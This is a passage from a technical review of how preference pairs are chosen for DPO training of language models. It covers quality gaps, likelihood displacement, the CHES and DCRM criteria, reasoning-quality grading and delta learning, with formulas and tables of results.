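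Suppose the scores for one prompt range from 1.5 to 8.6, with a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The target score for the rejected response is two standard deviations below the mean, or 6.0 − 2 × 1.0 = 4.0. If the nearest response scores 4.1, pairing it with the best response gives a gap of 4.5, instead of the 7.1 between best and worst.

For smaller budgets, Xiao and colleagues suggest choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random ones. They describe the rejected response as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution averages about μ − 1.2σ, which is still within the range that worked. With this rule, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop at the end for Llama-3 8B Instruct.

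The gain is small for so much extra sampling. Best-over-worst pairs from five samples gave 45.23% in Xiao and colleagues' own runs, but SimPO's developers had reported 48.2% for the same recipe. The result with eighty times as many samples was less than one point above that reported figure.

### Why the worst response stops being useful

When Xiao and colleagues kept pairing the best response with the worst, Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 45.23% with 5 samples, 46.88% with 20, 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. Larger pools contain more extreme responses. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap between the best and worst of $n$ samples is roughly

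$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$$

This overstates the gap somewhat. The true values are about 2.3σ for 5 samples and 5.9σ for 400.

Xiao and colleagues argue that such a wide gap flattens the DPO loss, which leaves little to learn from and lets the model overfit to outliers. The best-over-worst pairs did have the lowest training loss of the six datasets tracked. But the reward model's scores don't appear in the DPO loss, and every pair starts with a margin of zero, whatever its quality gap. The loss can flatten early only if the model quickly learns to tell the two responses apart. More likely, the worst of 400 responses is often broken in some obvious way, so the model learns to avoid a failure it rarely produces.

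These experiments used chat data and provide little evidence about reasoning. Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 75.06% on GSM8K before training and between 75.15% and 77.26% after it, with no clear trend as the number of samples increased. A right-or-wrong label also can't rank the wrong responses, so a developer who wanted to reject a typical mistake instead of the strangest one would need a second score.

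Other work also found that DPO works poorly on pairs with narrow quality gaps. Pang, Zhu and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama-3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The wider the gap, the better the model did. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the smallest gaps, but it measures them by DPO's own log-ratios, so a small gap means that the model's implicit reward barely separates the better response from the worse one. Such pairs produce larger updates.

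### Why a shared opening cancels

DPO trains a model only from the point where the two responses differ. To see why, let $s$ be the shared opening, $u_c$ the rest of the chosen response and $u_r$ the rest of the rejected one. The log-probability of a response is that of $s$ plus that of its continuation given $s$. The part for $s$ is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the difference that DPO uses:

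$$\ell(y_c)-\ell(y_r)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u_c\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_c\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u_r\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_r\mid x,s)}$$

If a correct response reads "The 4 boxes hold 6 pens each, so 4 × 6 = 24" and a wrong one is identical up to "so" but continues "5 × 6 = 30", the shared opening cancels out in DPO's loss, and the training signal comes only from "4 × 6 = 24" and "5 × 6 = 30". *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that identical tokens needn't cancel when they follow different text, as "× 6 =" does here. It also notes that, because the shared opening cancels, DPO doesn't directly help when the model gives those opening tokens too low a probability.

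Cancellation seems to make similar pairs more useful, because it concentrates training on the mistake and what follows. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) takes this idea furthest by having an editor replace only the faulty span of a response, so that the original span and its replacement follow the same text. The paper writes out the DPO loss for such pairs but trains on the replacements with supervised learning, and leaves comparing the two methods to later work.

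### How the chosen response can lose probability

Similar pairs also carry a risk. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, which are the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_c-g_r$. Apart from a common positive factor, the log-probabilities then change by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c)\propto\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r)\propto g_c\cdot g_r-\|g_r\|^2$$

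*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) derives a more general version. The term $g_c\cdot g_r$ measures how much making one response more likely also makes the other more likely. Suppose $\|g_c\|^2$ is 4 and $\|g_r\|^2$ is 9. If the overlap is 1, the chosen response gains 3 and the rejected one loses 8. If the overlap is 5, the chosen response loses 1 and the rejected one loses 4. Both responses are then less likely, but the loss still falls because the margin widens by 3.

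Even when the responses overlap, training on a single pair can make the chosen response less likely only if $g_r$ is longer than $g_c$. Where the responses first differ also matters. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, DPO works as intended when two responses differ only in the last token. If they differ earlier and then continue alike, both will probably become less likely. In the pens example, making "× 6 =" less likely after "5" also makes it less likely after "4", because the model treats the two contexts almost identically. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the lost probability to a few outlier tokens that become far less likely.

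Pal and colleagues linked the problem to similar wording in 2024. As *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) recounts, they observed that DPO can lower accuracy on pairs with a small edit distance. Their remedy, DPO-Positive or DPOP, changes the margin to

$$\beta\big[\ell(y_c)-\ell(y_r)-\lambda\max(0,-\ell(y_c))\big]$$

DPOP's penalty applies only when the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model. With $\beta$ = 0.1, log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one give a DPO margin of 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 5, the penalty cancels that margin. According to *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, DPOP outperforms DPO particularly on pairs with small edit distances.

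### Likelihood displacement and the CHES filter

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" and show that it can occur with a single prompt and one-token responses. Their prompts asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they used DPO to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3 8B in the same way to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because most of the gain went to variants of "yes".

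To predict which pairs cause displacement, they defined the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. A hidden embedding is the vector that a model computes from the text so far and converts into probabilities for the next token. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected response,

$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\|H_c\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger drop in the chosen response's probability. If $H_c$ is (2, 1) and $H_r$ is (3, 2), the score is 8 − 5 = 3. If $H_r$ is (1, −1) instead, the score is 1 − 5 = −4. Longer rejected responses tend to have higher scores because they add more vectors to the sum, so Razin and colleagues also use a version that corrects for length.

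They tested the score on UltraFeedback by choosing five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest, and training separate models on each. Low-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely, but the higher a group's CHES, the more probability the chosen responses lost. When the pairs were ranked by edit distance instead, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every group, so the ranking was not a useful predictor. This is evidence against edit distance as a general warning sign, although UltraFeedback may contain few of the near-copies that worried Pal and colleagues.

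In another experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model being trained, preferred refusals to compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. The models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3 8B Instruct. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back.

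The danger may be smaller for mathematics than these results suggest. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each, and correctness filtering always pairs a right answer with a wrong one. Razin and colleagues also acknowledge that DPO's success in general tuning suggests displacement is often harmless there.

### Whether an NLL term prevents the harm

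Developers could instead keep similar pairs and add an NLL term to stop the chosen response's probability from falling. IRPO's results on GSM8K support this. In the refusal experiment, a supervised term on the chosen responses also kept refusals from falling, although filtering by CHES raised the refusal rate further.

However, the usual remedies made DPO less effective on UltraFeedback. Pang, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with each remedy and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge, so their figures are not comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues.

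| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.73 |
| Plain DPO | 9.37 |
| DPO with NLL term | 4.25 |
| DPOP | 4.53 |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, selected by CHES | 6.16 |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, selected by CHES | 8.13 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 |

The NLL term may have helped in one case and not the other because the chosen responses differed in quality. The term trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, and UltraFeedback's are poor targets, since supervised training on them alone lowered the win rate to 0.27%. IRPO's chosen responses were mostly correct solutions, which are much better targets. But good targets don't guarantee a gain, because the NLL term did little for Llama-3 8B on PCPO's pairs.

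The strength of the term, $\alpha$, also matters. Cho and colleagues plotted the loss for a chosen response with an initial probability of 0.4 and a rejected one with 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.1, the loss behaved like plain DPO, which can reach its minimum just by driving the rejected response's probability to zero. With $\alpha$ at 1, it favored the chosen response as intended, and at 10, it pulled the model far from the reference model.

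Pang, Zhu and colleagues propose MixDPO, which uses DPO on pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, then supervised training on the chosen responses of the other 7,387 pairs. Its success suggests that narrow-gap pairs can still be useful without their rejected responses. But the method is sensitive to the threshold, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 cut the win rate from 14.42% to 6.48%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also keep pairs that DPO handles badly, here pairs whose two responses have similar probabilities under the reference model. They make small random changes to the model and check which ones raise the chosen response's probability while lowering the rejected one's. They then update the model in line with those changes, aiming for both effects instead of only a wider margin.

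### DCRM, which combines gap and distance

Large distances cause a different problem, because the model can learn differences in style that have nothing to do with correctness. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained Llama-2 7B on GSM8K with human solutions as chosen and the model's own as rejected, and accuracy fell from 23.88% to 18.20%. The model began to write repetitive sentences full of meaningless calculations, apparently because the human solutions contained more digits.

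Their remedy is to look for pairs with a large quality gap relative to the total difference. The distance-calibrated reward margin is

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function from the DPO loss, $r_\Delta$ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, $e_\Delta$ is their edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. With a reward gap of 0.03, the numerator is about 0.0075. If the edit distance is 400 and the log-probability difference is 30, DCRM is 0.0075/431, or about 0.000017. Halving the edit distance to 200 nearly doubles DCRM. The scale of the reward model also matters. ArmoRM's gaps averaged a few hundredths, and at that size the numerator is roughly proportional to the gap. If gaps were typically 5 or more,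 the numerator would stay close to 0.5, and differences in DCRM would come almost entirely from the denominator.

Huang and Goyal compared several ways of building pairs for the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. These are the results for Llama-2 7B Chat, whose length-controlled win rate was 12.57% before training. Huang and Goyal averaged the DCRM values and rescaled them for readability.

| Source of the two responses | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | DCRM | Win rate |
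|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, best and worst of five | 427 | 32 | 4.54 | 22.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, best and worst of five | 370 | 92 | 2.87 | 15.89 |
| Mistral 7B, best and worst of five | 526 | 159 | 1.59 | 15.49 |
| One from Gemma and one from Mistral, ranked by ArmoRM | 542 | 226 | 1.13 | 14.13 |
| Same responses, Gemma's always chosen | 542 | 226 | 0.43 | 13.26 |

Across all the datasets and three small models, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain in win rate. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for log-probability difference. On two other chat tests, DCRM's correlations were 0.49 and 0.20. But the datasets also differ in who wrote the responses, and a model may learn more from its own responses for reasons unrelated to DCRM.

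Selecting new pairs from a fixed pool is a fairer test. Huang and Goyal took each model's own five responses and chose the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the widest reward gap. The win rate rose from 22.80% to 24.77% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 27.03% to 28.08% for Gemma 2B, but only from 22.36% to 22.41% for Llama-2. When they removed the reward gap from the formula, so that it picked the closest pair, Llama-2 reached 14.81%. When they removed edit distance instead, Llama-2 reached 24.04%, higher than with the full formula, but it did worse on both other tests.

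### What fits together and what conflicts

Much of the evidence is consistent with preferring pairs that differ clearly in quality and little else. Llama-2 learned little from the closest pairs when Huang and Goyal selected them without considering quality, and pairs of two refusals did damage. PCPO also selects similar responses, but it uses gold answers to ensure that they differ in correctness. The trouble with best-over-worst pairs might also be partly due to how different the responses are, since the worst response in a large pool probably has little in common with the best, though Xiao and colleagues did not measure this.

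The results on probability are harder to reconcile. DCRM favors pairs whose responses have similar log-probabilities under the reference model, whereas Diwan and colleagues keep pairs whose log-probabilities differ. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also found better results when the rejected responses had low probability under the reference model. All three report gains. DCRM uses the total for the whole response and the other two use an average per token, but no experiment has shown that this difference explains the disagreement.

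DCRM and the CHES filter also conflict, because DCRM favors pairs of similar responses and the filter removes them. But the pairs DCRM favors may not be the ones the filter removes, since edit distance did not predict displacement and CHES did. For mathematics, no one has yet run an experiment that holds the quality gap fixed and varies the distance between right and wrong solutions. Until someone does, developers who train on similar pairs can at least track the log-probability of the chosen responses, which DPO already computes.

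## Choosing pairs by the quality of the reasoning

Checking the answer can't rank two correct solutions or two failed attempts against each other. Ranking them requires grading the reasoning itself, which researchers have done using follow-up questions, a judge model, or a measure of how much each step helps to predict the answer.

### Grading a solution with follow-up questions

Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, grade the reasoning behind a multiple-choice answer by checking whether it also settles the other options. Their method, CREST, works as follows:

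1. The model writes sixteen rationales for each question, a rationale being the reasoning before the answer, and picks an option after each one.
2. For every option, a follow-up question asks whether that option is the correct answer. The model answers with the rationale in front of it, and the rationale's grade is the number of follow-up questions it gets right.
3. Supervised training uses the rationales that led to the right option and have a high enough grade.
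4. A program builds two sets of pairs. The answer set prefers rationales with a right answer to those with a wrong one. The grade set contains only right answers and prefers the higher grade.
5. DPO trains the model on a random mix, in which a fraction $\lambda$ of the pairs comes from the grade set.

Suppose the invented pool came from a question with four options, and r1, r2 and r3 had grades of 4, 3 and 1. The answer set would contain the usual fifteen pairs, and the grade set would add r1 over r2, r1 over r3 and r2 over r3.

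One question in their data asks what you need to be connected to in order to share files. The right option is "computer network", and "wires" is one of the wrong ones. A rationale graded 2 out of 5 reaches the right answer but also says that you can connect with wires and share files, which leaves both options open. A rationale graded 5 explains what freeways, radio and wires are before giving "computer network" as the answer.

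However, a rationale can score above half without supporting the right option. With five options, a rationale that firmly supports a wrong one still gets 3 out of 5 follow-up questions right, because it correctly rules out the other three wrong options. About 60% of the wrong-answer rationales on CommonsenseQA got this grade. A rationale so vague that the model answers "not correct" for every option would get 4 out of 5. Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak acknowledge that counting all follow-up questions equally doesn't show whether a rationale supports the right option or only eliminates wrong ones.

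CREST was tested on ReClor (logic questions from graduate-school entrance exams), ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. The table gives accuracy for the base versions of two models.

| Training | ReClor, Llama-3 8B | ARC, Llama-3 8B | CommonsenseQA, Llama-3 8B | ReClor, Gemma 7B | ARC, Gemma 7B | CommonsenseQA, Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all right answers | 64.4 | 80.7 | 78.5 | 66.9 | 83.4 | 80.0 |
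| Supervised, filtered by grade | 66.1 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 67.9 | 84.2 | 80.5 |
| CREST (filter, then DPO) | 69.5 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 70.0 | 84.5 | 80.7 |
| Supervised on answers only, no rationale | 77.4 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 81.9 | 85.6 | 84.4 |

Filtering by grade raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.7 points, although it left less data to train on. The further gain from DPO comes from both sets of pairs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the grade. On ReClor, the researchers also varied $\lambda$. More pairs from the grade set raised accuracy on the hard questions and lowered it on the easy ones, which contain biases that a model can exploit. Overall accuracy peaked at $\lambda$ = 0.6.

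GPT-4o then rated the rationales of the Llama models on 100 ReClor questions. DPO on the answer set alone raised the score for logical correctness from 3.28 to 3.41 but lowered the score for robust reasoning from 2.92 to 2.81. With the mix, the scores were 3.51 and 2.95. These differences are small for 100 questions, but they are consistent with the results on the hard set.

As the last row of the table shows, models trained to name an option without any reasoning scored 8 to 12 points higher on ReClor than those trained with CREST, so improving the rationales was not the easiest way to raise accuracy there. The follow-up questions take about 2 of the 42 GPU-hours for a full run, but they need a list of options, which most mathematics problems don't have.

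### Separate rules for problems solved always, sometimes or never

*Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement* (Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a judge model instead, and changes the pairing rule according to how often the model being trained solves the problem. It samples four responses per problem, and the judge rates each explanation for logical coherence, clarity, relevance, depth of argument and factual accuracy.

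- **Always solved:** the explanation with the highest score is chosen over one with a lower score.
- **Sometimes solved:** the best-scored right response is chosen over a wrong response with a lower score.
- **Never solved:** the original model receives the gold answer and writes an argument for it, which is chosen over one of the failed attempts.

The invented pool falls in the middle group. If the judge rated r4 more convincing than every right response, r4 could not be the rejected one, so the rule skips the most persuasive mistakes. The rule for unsolved problems has a different risk. A model that has the answer can make up steps to reach it, and anchored alignment has no check for this like PACE's.

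The researchers first trained Llama-3 8B Instruct to give answers only, which raised accuracy but made its explanations worse. They then compared their rule with pairs ranked by the judge alone, using the original Llama model as the judge in both cases. A larger Llama model rated the final explanations against the original model's, and the last two columns give the share of wins minus the share of losses.

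| Test set | Accuracy, judge only | Accuracy, anchored | Explanations, judge only | Explanations, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 48.3 | 51.1 | −13.9 | −4.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.9 | 82.0 | −3.2 | +3.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 46.0 | 46.6 | −5.9 | +6.9 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 87.0 | 87.0 | −9.1 | −7.0 |

Explanations improved on all four sets, but accuracy rose clearly only on AQuA-RAT, where the reported spread is 2 to 3 points. The two methods treat always-solved problems almost identically, so the advantage of anchored alignment comes from using the gold answer on the other problems. The experiment shows that a judge works better with gold answers than without them. Villa-Arenas and colleagues did not test plain right-over-wrong pairs, so it is still unknown whether the judge adds anything to them.

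### Measuring what each step adds

A third grade needs no judge. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoME*, trained a model to operate a phone. Before each action, it summarizes the screen, plans the next subtask and decides what to do. The information gain of a step is the rise in the log-probability of the correct action $a$ once that step is known:

$$\text{IG}_e=\log\frac{p(a\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_e)}{p(a\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{e-1})}$$

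Here $t_e$ is the text of step $e$, and separately trained models estimate the probabilities. Suppose the probability of the correct action is 0.2 at the start, 0.4 after the summary, 0.3 after the plan and 0.6 after the decision. The three gains are 0.69, −0.29 and 0.69, so the total is positive even though the plan made the correct action less likely.

When all ten sampled responses to a screen are correct, the chosen response comes from those in which every step has a positive gain. It is the one with the highest reward, which is the total gain multiplied by the accuracy of the action. The rejected response has the lowest total gain among the others. Adding these pairs to the ordinary right-over-wrong pairs raised the share of correct actions on AITZ, a set of phone tasks, from 65.93% to 66.98%. Extra data alone doesn't explain this, because adding pairs from screens where all ten responses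 were wrong, with the annotated solution as the chosen response, lowered the share to 64.07%. The improvement of about one point is the most direct evidence that ranking right answers against each other helps. However, it comes from short, structured reasoning about phone screens, and nobody has shown that it carries over to long mathematical solutions.

### All four combinations of right and wrong

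If the quality of the reasoning matters more than the answer, training on pairs should still help when both answers are right, both are wrong, or the chosen response has the wrong answer and the rejected one has the right answer. Lee and colleagues tested this in *Decomposing the Delta* by training Nemotron-8B on responses from Nemotron-4B, a smaller reasoning model from Nvidia. All four combinations of right and wrong answers improved accuracy on mathematics, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%.

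On science and theorem questions outside the training domain, right-over-wrong pairs again did best:

| Chosen over rejected | Accuracy outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Right over wrong | 57.26 |
| Wrong over wrong | 57.09 |
| Right over right | 56.72 |
| Wrong over right | 56.63 |

Pairs did a little better when the rejected response was wrong than when it was right, whether or not the chosen response was right. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning transfers better than learning to imitate correct solutions.

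These differences are too small to be strong evidence. The mathematics figure is a plain average over seven test sets, two of which have only 30 problems, so consistently solving one more of those problems adds almost half a point. I roughly estimate that sampling noise alone gives each average a standard error of about half a point. Four equally good models would then typically differ by about a point from best to worst, which is nearly the spread in the experiment. The starting score is also noisy, and if it came out low by chance, all four sets of pairs would look helpful. The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint of each run, which favors every trained model over the untrained one.

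The gain from wrong-over-right pairs is the most surprising result, but it may have little to do with reasoning quality. DPO can change things unrelated to which response is better, such as how long the model writes, and a change like that could have produced the gain. Training on randomly labeled pairs would have measured this effect, but the researchers didn't do so. They also used only one starting model, which already scored above 90% on two of the seven test sets. The experiment shows that reversed labels did no visible harm in this case, but it can't establish that correctness is a minor part of the signal in general.

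### Wrong answers over worse ones

The case for wrong-over-wrong pairs is stronger on problems that a model rarely solves, because filtering for correctness leaves few responses to use as the preferred one. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks in which some mistakes are measurably smaller than others. One task is to find the length of the shortest path through a network. If the shortest path has length 5 and the longest has length 15, an answer of 8 scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, and an answer of 11 scores 0.4.

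"Varying Shades of Wrong" uses only wrong answers and tests several ways to predict which of two is less wrong. Preferring the more frequent answer was right at most 56.6% of the time, barely better than chance, which is a problem for any voting rule that pairs two wrong answers. The best method was right 70.9% of the time. It had GPT-4o grade the answers and kept only the 10% of pairs whose grades differed most.

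The researchers then trained Llama-3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs at a time. The table compares wrong-over-wrong pairs selected this way with right-over-wrong pairs. Both kinds of pairs use only the Llama model's own answers.

| Task | Before | Wrong over wrong | Right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords (facts) | 55.5 | 58.4 | 80.5 |
| COM² (common sense) | 66.9 | 68.1 | 69.2 |
| Shortest path | 14.2 | 29.2 | 15.3 |
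| Biographies | 2.7 | 7.5 | – |

Training on wrong-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across all the ways the researchers selected them. Right-over-wrong pairs worked far better on Knowledge Crosswords, where the model already solved more than half of the problems. They barely helped on shortest paths, where it solved few, possibly because right answers were too scarce. When the researchers added answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, accuracy on shortest paths reached 26.8% with right-over-wrong pairs, still a little below the 30.3% with wrong-over-wrong pairs.

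Each test set had only about 40 to 60 questions, so the smaller differences mean little. The model also may not have learned from degrees of wrongness. When the researchers ranked the shortest-path answers by their true scores instead of GPT-4o's grades, accuracy reached only 18.2%. Across all tasks, Yao and colleagues found no significant link between how well a method ranked the wrong answers and how much the model's accuracy improved. GPT-4o's grades may have reflected some other property of the responses, such as a more careful search. Keeping only the pairs with the largest differences in grade may also have mattered more than ranking the answers correctly.

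### The delta learning hypothesis

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make the general claim behind these results, which is that a model can learn from the quality gap between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes. They require that supervised training on the chosen response doesn't help the model, and that preference training on the pair makes the model's responses better than the chosen one.

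Their simplest experiment uses the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. Supervised training on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading responses chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1. The model learned the direction of the difference but no limit, and made almost every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in each response left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The results support the hypothesis but also show a risk, because training amplifies whatever difference the pairs share, useful or not.

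For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues took the prompts used to train Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers had used large models to write responses and GPT-4o to grade them. Geng and colleagues instead generated responses with two small models from the same family. They always chose the larger model's response and rejected the smaller one's, with no grading. They used these pairs to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 from before its own preference training. The second column gives the average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses, and the last column gives the trained model's average across eleven benchmarks.

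| Preference pairs | Chosen model's own average | GSM8K | MATH | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

The best of the datasets built with small Qwen models matched the original. But these models were "weak" only on average across all benchmarks, and they were better at some tasks than the model they helped to train. The 3B model scored 63.1% on MATH, about twice the trained model's starting score of 31.2%, so the gain there could occur without learning from weak data. More than a third of the overall gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a test of general replies. The clearest evidence that a model can learn from weaker data is on GSM8K, where the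 1.5B model scored only 66.2% but its responses helped raise a stronger model from 76.0% to 79.8%.

Treating the larger model's response as the chosen one is a crude rule, but it agreed with GPT-4o's preference on 80.5% of pairs. Relabeling the data with GPT-4o did not improve the average, which was 62.9% with relabeling and 63.4% without it.

The researchers then built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the paired responses' scores widened to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Improving the chosen responses helped little once they were as good as the trained model's own. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model lowered the trained model's score below its starting point, and both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect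 that when even the rejected response is much better than the trained model's own, DPO makes good behavior less likely.

They also tested whether the direction of preference matters. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 63.9% to 64.3% when they trained it to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model, and fell to 63.2% when they reversed the pairs. In *Decomposing the Delta*, training on pairs that preferred a wrong answer to a right one brought a gain. These results don't directly conflict, because the response with the wrong answer may still have the better reasoning. In both cases, though, the changes were about a point or less.

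### Why the errors of two weak models can cancel

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. The true rule is a direction $\theta^*$ in a high-dimensional space, which sets the boundary between the two labels. Each model is also a direction, and its accuracy depends only on its cosine with $\theta^*$. The student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's.

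Where the teachers agree, their labels cancel. Where they disagree, the update moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one, so on average it follows the difference between their directions. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher with $\theta^*$. Then the student's cosine initially changes at a rate proportional to

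$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,n$$

where $n$ measures how far the student's own errors overlap with the errors in the teachers' difference. Suppose the student's cosine is 0.8 and the teachers' are 0.5 and 0.3. The first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves as long as $n$ is below 0.09. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, unrelated errors typically overlap by only about 0.02. The student can therefore learn from two teachers that are both much worse than it is.

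The argument assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated. Language models train on much of the same text and share many mistakes, so $n$ could be larger for them. Even in the simple case, training for too long lets the student pick up the teachers' errors.

### Five dimensions of reasoning quality

Lee and colleagues extended the hypothesis to reasoning models. They took chosen responses from s1-7B and rejected ones from s1-3B, two small reasoning models, without checking any answers. Nemotron-8B improved about as much on these pairs as on pairs of correct (chosen) and incorrect (rejected) responses from DeepSeek's much stronger R1. However, supervised training on the s1-7B responses made Nemotron-8B worse.

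To find out how the responses in such pairs differ, they had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rate every response from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and averaged five ratings for each. The last two columns of the table show how much higher the chosen responses scored than those of s1-3B.

| Dimension | What the judge checks | Lead of s1-7B | Lead of s1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Uses the values and constraints in the problem | 1.06 | 1.71 |
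| Strategy coherence | The overall plan suits the problem | 0.92 | 1.76 |
| Step coherence | Each step follows from the one before | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| Computational precision | No errors in arithmetic or signs | 0.85 | 1.67 |
| Signal-to-noise | Little repetition or digression | 0.53 | 1.21 |

Using a stronger model to write the chosen responses widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses on every dimension. Accuracy barely changed on mathematics but rose on science and programming. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to the wider gap. But s1-3B wrote every rejected response, so the gap widened only when the chosen responses improved, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

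They also used the ratings to select pairs. From 16,500 pairs that preferred a response from s1-32B to one from s1-3B, they kept the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 with the largest rating gap on one dimension and trained a model on each subset. On the harder mathematics sets, training on all the pairs raised the average from about 56.4% to 60%. Every subset of 5,000 came within 0.65 points of that result, and the best subset of 1,000 raised the starting average by 2.3 points. Selecting by step coherence gave the best or nearly the best result in most cases.

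This is a useful saving in training time, but it doesn't show that the ratings found better pairs. The comparison doesn't include random subsets of the same size. If 5,000 random pairs also reached 60%, the ratings would be unnecessary. The selection also didn't hold correctness fixed. The pairs with the largest gaps are probably those where s1-3B failed and s1-32B succeeded, so checking the final answer might have picked many of the same ones.

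The case for step coherence is weaker still. At 1,000 pairs, the subsets for step coherence and strategy coherence shared 87.1% of their pairs, so any difference between the models trained on them came from the other 130 or so pairs and chance. Factuality and signal-to-noise are easier to tell apart because their subsets shared only 28.1%. All the ratings come from one judge model, and another might distinguish bad plans from bad steps differently. The results support selecting pairs with a clear gap in judged quality more than they support using any one dimension.

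### Strong and weak generators in released models

Developers have adopted the approach for released models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, calls a high contrast between the two responses critical for gains from DPO. The developers combined two kinds of pairs. The first kind follows the delta learning recipe, in which the chosen response comes from a stronger model than the rejected one. For the second, a GPT model judged the responses, and the developers lowered the quality of the rejected ones to widen the gap.

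The judged pairs with the wider gap clearly outperformed the preference data from OLMo 2, the previous generation. The two kinds of pairs improved different benchmarks, and combining them worked better overall than using either alone. However, the chosen and rejected responses differed in length as well as quality. In about one pair in five, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer, so training on these pairs may also teach a model to write more.

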